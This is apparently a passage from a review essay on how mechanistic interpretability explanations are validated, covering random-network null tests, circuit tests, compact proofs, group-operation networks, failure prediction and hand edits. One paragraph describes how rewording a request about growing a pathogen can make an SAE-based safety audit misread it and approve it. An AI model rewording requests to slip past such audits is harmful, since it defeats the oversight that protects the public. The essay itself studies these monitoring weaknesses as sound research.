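The test therefore needs some limit on the map's complexity. Without one, it can't reject any algorithm that gives the right answers, which makes this a stronger argument for parsimony than most. A short algorithm may need an enormous map, so counting only the algorithm's parts is a mistake.

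But the argument doesn't determine the right limit. As one Pythia model trained, linear maps became more successful at roughly the same rate as the model itself improved, while the most complex maps succeeded from the start. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively appealing for this reason, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They also cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Testing on random networks can detect maps that are too flexible, but not maps that are too restrictive, because those pass easily.

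### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed an early set of statistical tests for circuits. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. They allowed a difference of up to 10 percentage points from an even chance.
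- Independence: after they ablate the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: every edge matters. To judge this, they add a random path to the circuit and measure how much the output changes when they remove one of its edges. An edge of the original circuit should usually have a larger effect.

They tested two circuits that people had built into small models and four that researchers had found in trained ones:

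| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a clear violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often bad circuits pass these two tests. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that did far better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

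The minimality test applies the milder form of Ockham's razor. Using it, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit for choosing a later year, and about 20% from the one for choosing the right name, without making either circuit less faithful. The test assumes that the added path is useless. If that path contained a backup mechanism, useful edges could look unnecessary by comparison.

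All four discovered circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These comparisons show that a circuit is in an unusually important part of the network, while comparisons with random weights show whether training produced the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later described this work as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends and extended the approach to probes and other methods.

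### Structure that random networks inherit

Defenders of SAEs can reply that random networks aren't empty, so a high score on one may be correct. Language has sparse structure of its own, because any given word or topic appears in only a few passages. Heap and colleagues show that a random layer can preserve such structure. Suppose the input to a layer is

*x* = *Dz* + noise

where *z* is a list of features, most of them near zero, and the columns of *D* are their directions. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

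*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

Only the directions of the features in *z* change, so an SAE could in principle find the features again. Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random inputs through a small random network with a nonlinear step, an SAE could describe the outputs nearly as sparsely as when the inputs had sparse features.

This is a good reply to the claim that every feature found in a random network is imaginary, because a label such as "this latent is active on the word 'papers'" can be true of a random network. The control also supports the reply, since label scores fall to near chance when tokens no longer have consistent embeddings. But the reply doesn't justify using a high score as evidence that a network has learned a concept or uses it in a computation.

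*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, also uses random models as a matched reference, to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenization, and fitting procedure. Researchers could likewise report an SAE's label score as the difference between the scores for the trained network and a random one. They would still have to choose which random network to use, and one that keeps the trained embeddings will usually leave a smaller difference.

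### What a null test can validate

If a criterion gives high scores to trained networks and low scores to random ones, a high score is evidence that the network learned something. The explanation with the highest score may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues' two barely overlapping GPT-2 circuits would presumably both score higher than random circuits of the same size, so we couldn't use that comparison to tell which one the network uses.

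*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a related point with a redundant network, like the one containing C₁ and C₂. Two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike can choose between them. Another experiment can help. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0.

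*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It makes the same criticism of faithfulness and of scores for whether a feature has a single meaning. A description can score well on both even if the proposed mechanism accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

A criterion that fails a null test may still be useful. Label scores could fail to separate trained networks from random ones and still rank the latents within a trained network correctly. But Heap and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that ranking. Latents active on fewer different tokens tended to have higher label scores in the random networks and, to a lesser extent, in the trained ones. The trained networks also had latents that were active on many tokens and still scored well, and these are the best candidates for learned concepts. A researcher who keeps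 only the highest-scoring latents may discard some of them while keeping simple word detectors, which can also be found in a random network.

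## Whether chosen explanations succeed at tasks not used to choose them

A new task can sometimes show which of two explanations of a network is right, which comparing the network with random ones can't do. Suppose a small circuit and a large one fit the same data, but only the small one implies that the network will fail on longer inputs. A researcher can test this by running the network on longer inputs. They can interpret the result without deciding which circuit is simpler or whether simplicity matters, so new tasks are the best candidates for independent validation.

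Researchers have used explanations to prove facts about a network, predict its behaviour and edit it. Success at any of these tasks is evidence for the explanation, but it is evidence for the rule used to choose it only if the rejected explanations would have done worse.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The compact proofs that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate highly come from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network's one attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

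When a program turns this explanation into a proof of the network's minimum accuracy, it assumes the worst wherever the explanation leaves something out, replacing the missing signal with whatever value does the most damage. These are the averages for four kinds of proof:

| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 17 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
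| Use the network's division into three paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

A proved minimum does not depend on any view about simplicity. It holds even if the explanation is false, since a false explanation can only lower the minimum that the program proves. Ranking explanations by their proofs is less independent of simplicity. Trying every input gives the highest provable minimum without any explanation, so an explanation can only improve on that method by reducing the computation the proof needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a proof that needs little computation as a simple one, so on their view the ranking still favors simplicity.

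One way to avoid this problem is to give every explanation the same amount of compute and compare the figures proved. Gross and colleagues made a similar comparison across networks and found that, among proofs of the same type and length, the proved figure was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. This is evidence that the method gives more faithful explanations higher figures when compute is held fixed. They did not test whether shorter explanations are more often right.

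A low figure can reflect the way someone wrote the proof rather than the quality of the explanation. The proofs in the last two rows of the table rely on the same explanation and take about the same amount of computation, but the cruder one proves half as much because it lets one input number take two different values in different parts of the calculation.

### The dispute over group operations

Proofs later helped with the real disagreement between two teams that had given incompatible accounts of the same kind of network. The network learns to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. Given "swap the first two items" and "reverse the order", for example, it has to name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 pairs.

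Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. There were four lines of evidence:

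- Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs.
- The weights at the input and output looked like tables for looking up those matrices.
- The researchers could recover the product of the matrices from the neurons' activations.
- Ablating the product ruined the network's performance, while ablating what the account treated as noise did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In one of their examples, a neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the two cancel out exactly when the combined permutation puts a particular item in a particular place. The set of all permutations that do this is an example of a coset. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and neurons that cover all of them are enough to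 identify any permutation.

When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also tested whether the numbers have to cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both numbers and fell to zero when they reversed only one. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account would also appear if the network used cosets.

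Ablations had supported both accounts, so they couldn't distinguish between them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices permute a small set of vectors. In the most common case there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. A network that worked exactly like this would treat all pairs of permutations alike, so checking one pair would prove that it gets all 14,400 right.

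Real networks only approximate this ideal, so the program also calculates how far the two could differ. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network, and the difference could reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must also give the right answer.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and proved an accuracy of 100%. Using the vector account took 0.75 seconds and proved an average of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. On inspection, they found that the account didn't hold for 45 networks, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%, so the 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall average.

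The coset account never yielded a proven accuracy above 0%. It requires the numbers to cancel in the right cases but sets no minimum size for their sum in the others, so the program has to assume the worst case. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful figure from it either.

They warn that a figure of 0% is only weak evidence against an account, because they may have been too pessimistic in translating cosets into a proof. They also proposed one of the accounts they were comparing. But they had a second reason to doubt the earlier tests, because they repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account can't explain and got results in the same direction as before.

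The case supports coherence more than parsimony. The vector account implies both earlier findings about individual neurons, and any neuron input that fits both findings also fits the vector account. It therefore unifies the two findings, but by making more specific claims than either, so a researcher who preferred whichever account claimed less would not have chosen it.

Wu and colleagues' explanation also corrected a measure of simplicity. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer families of small matrices, but they found only a loose trend. Networks learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explain that the first family needs at least 5 vectors and the second at least 10, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. How often networks learn each family follows this minimum number of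 vectors, not the size of the matrices. Networks did seem to prefer simple solutions, but researchers could measure this properly only after finding a better explanation. The pattern was already known when Wu and colleagues proposed the new measure, so the measure would be worth testing on other mathematical groups.

### Proofs for larger models

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single list of latents to describe several layers. So far, the procedure can prove useful things about a single layer of neurons, but not about a whole language model.

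The main obstacle is that errors build up. If each of ten layers might double an error of 0.01, the program has to allow for an error of about 10 at the end. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they do. In that case, a good explanation of a large network could fail to produce a useful proof.

Part of the error in the crosscoder proof arises when several latents affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplied about 30% of the total input to each neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% and reduced the accuracy of the reconstructed activations almost not at all. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties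 made the reconstruction less accurate. The description of the computation could therefore be simplified to some extent with little loss of accuracy, but the training targeted the same kind of simplicity that improves results on this test.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result about how far an SAE can depart from the activations it describes when someone replaces words with synonyms. They give an example in which rewording a request about growing a pathogen makes the most active latents describe workplace culture instead. A safety auditor who relied on those latents would approve the request.

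They retrained an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 to stay accurate under such changes. The largest error they couldn't rule out fell by about 90%, and the average number of active latents fell by 81%, to 13.9. The sparser SAE was also more accurate, but there is no reason to credit sparsity, because the retraining aimed directly at accuracy on reworded inputs. The interpretation was still fragile, since they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active latents would stay in the top 20. Some of this fragility may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the method can't yet handle the whole model.

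### Predicting a failure

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, which have much smaller circuits than ordinary models, provide a clear example of a successful prediction. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

One circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges, and works in three steps:

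1. One channel detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages this signal over the preceding text and treats the result as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head checks whether the depth is above a threshold. If it is, the model writes two closing brackets.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, the same as one among five, but two among a hundred give only 0.02. The circuit therefore implies that the model will close a nested list with too few brackets if the list is long enough. The full, unablated model made this mistake, and its errors followed the strength of the depth signal. Gao and colleagues also used the circuit to cause the opposite mistake. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead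 of one.

These results are independent of parsimony in the most important sense, because anyone can check them by counting the closing brackets. However, Gao and colleagues trained the models to be simple and picked the circuits for their apparent simplicity. If simplicity needs support from facts about networks, the researchers created the supporting fact themselves. The small circuit also omits the 283 edges that connect its channels to the rest of the network, and another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges.

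Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is the most interesting result for parsimony because nobody had trained those models to have few weights. It suggests that they also average, but other mechanisms could cause the same failure. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a larger circuit with the same faithfulness would have predicted the failure equally well. It might have, if it contained the same averaging step.

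### When the simpler version predicts worse

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing simple and complex descriptions of the same network against each other. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified an attention head by keeping only the main directions in the vectors that determine where it attends, and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

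On bracket patterns from training, the simplified network needed only four directions to agree almost perfectly with the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Keeping all 32 directions would have reproduced the original exactly. A researcher who chose the fewest directions that worked on the training patterns would therefore have chosen a version that did worse on new ones.

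Another simplification made the head attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original network on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Simplified versions can thus make a network look less or more capable than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between simplified and original versions of larger models that complete code, especially for predictions that require following a precise rule.

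This is evidence against choosing the simplest version that fits a narrow set of inputs. It doesn't show that complex explanations are generally better, since a version with all 32 directions does best only because it leaves nothing out.

### Editing a network by hand

If an explanation is right about what a part does, changing that part should have the expected result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on their 67-million-parameter language model, whose weights they had split into simple subcomponents. They found six subcomponents in one weight matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They tried to change one of them so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

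The researchers kept the direction that this subcomponent reads and replaced the direction it writes to with one that strongly favours "o". The edited model then gave "o" a high probability after the start of an emoticon. Colons have many other uses, so the edit worked only because the subcomponent responds differently to colons that start emoticons.

To judge the side effects, they compared the edit with adapters, which are small trained changes to the same weight matrix. They trained the adapters to produce "o" in the same places and otherwise leave the model's predictions alone:

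| Method | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Not smaller than the hand edit's |
| Adapter trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

With enough examples, ordinary training therefore changed the model with fewer side effects than the hand edit based on the explanation. The comparison slightly favours training, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples. They suggest that hand edits may be most useful where labelled examples are scarce, and that a better choice of writing direction might reduce the side effects. Barez and colleagues also see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and controlling a model reliably.

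The successful edit is good evidence that the subcomponent responds to emoticons, but weak evidence for choosing explanations by parsimony, because Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example. They chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else, so they knew beforehand that the explanation would be simple. They also didn't try an edit based on a more complex explanation of the same behaviour.

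### Successful explanations that are false

An explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. In the invented network that sorts questions from statements, the false explanation that only punctuation matters correctly predicts that setting the mark unit to zero will make the network call every question a statement. The total falls from 4 to 2, and it must exceed 2 for the network to answer "question". Someone could therefore use the false explanation to stop the network from ever giving that answer.

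The opposite edit shows that the explanation is mistaken. It implies that setting the mark unit to 2 will turn statements into questions, but the total only reaches 2 and the answer doesn't change. One successful edit is therefore much weaker evidence than several successful edits that would each fail for a different reason if the explanation were wrong. The first success still has some value for people who care only about prediction and use, but they would need to know which other edits would fail before relying on the explanation for anything else.

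A different objection is that even a true and successful explanation may owe nothing to its simplicity. The bracket circuit predicted the failure on long lists because it was right about the averaging, and having only four edges may have had nothing to do with it. Simple explanations could also do well overall because they happen to fit better. Suppose researchers compare 200 pairs of circuits on new tasks, with these invented results:

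| | Pairs | Pairs in which the smaller circuit predicts better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller circuit was more faithful | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| Both were equally faithful | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Larger circuit was more faithful | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 124 (62%) |

The 62% is weak evidence for parsimony, because the smaller circuit does no better than chance when the two circuits are equally faithful, which is when researchers need parsimony to choose between them. The match between the corrected L0 and success at classifying texts may have a similar problem, because changing an SAE's L0 also changes its reconstruction error.

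### A controlled comparison

To separate simplicity from fit, researchers would have to hold fit constant. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Bushnaq and colleagues set out to do this, and Friedman and colleagues varied simplicity without matching fit exactly. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect many behaviours from many networks, including ordinary ones that nobody trained to be sparse.
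2. For each behaviour, find two explanations of different sizes that are equally faithful on the same inputs, with several types of ablation.
3. Record the size of each explanation by edge count and description length before testing it.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know the sizes to pick new inputs and edits for which the explanations make different predictions.
5. Run the full network and count how often the smaller explanation is right when the larger one is wrong.

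If size made no difference, the smaller explanation would do better in about half of these comparisons. It would be very unlikely to do better in 130 out of 200 by chance. The score would depend on what the full network does, so it wouldn't favour small explanations by design.

The fourth step matters because researchers often get ideas for new tests from the explanation they already prefer. Gao and colleagues thought to test long lists because their circuit computes an average. With a larger circuit, they might have thought of a test that the small one would fail.

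The larger explanations also need to be plausible alternatives to the smaller ones. If researchers made them by adding edges that have no effect, the experiment would test only the mild rule against useless parts. Some pairs would therefore have to come from separate searches with equal computing time. Researchers could test coherence the same way by matching explanations for size as well as fit and comparing those with high and low label scores.

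The results could also help decide between the first two views. If simplicity is a sign of truth everywhere, smaller explanations should outperform larger ones in both ordinary and weight-sparse networks. If it is a sign of truth only because of facts about training, they should do so more often in weight-sparse networks, and might have no advantage in networks with many backup parts.
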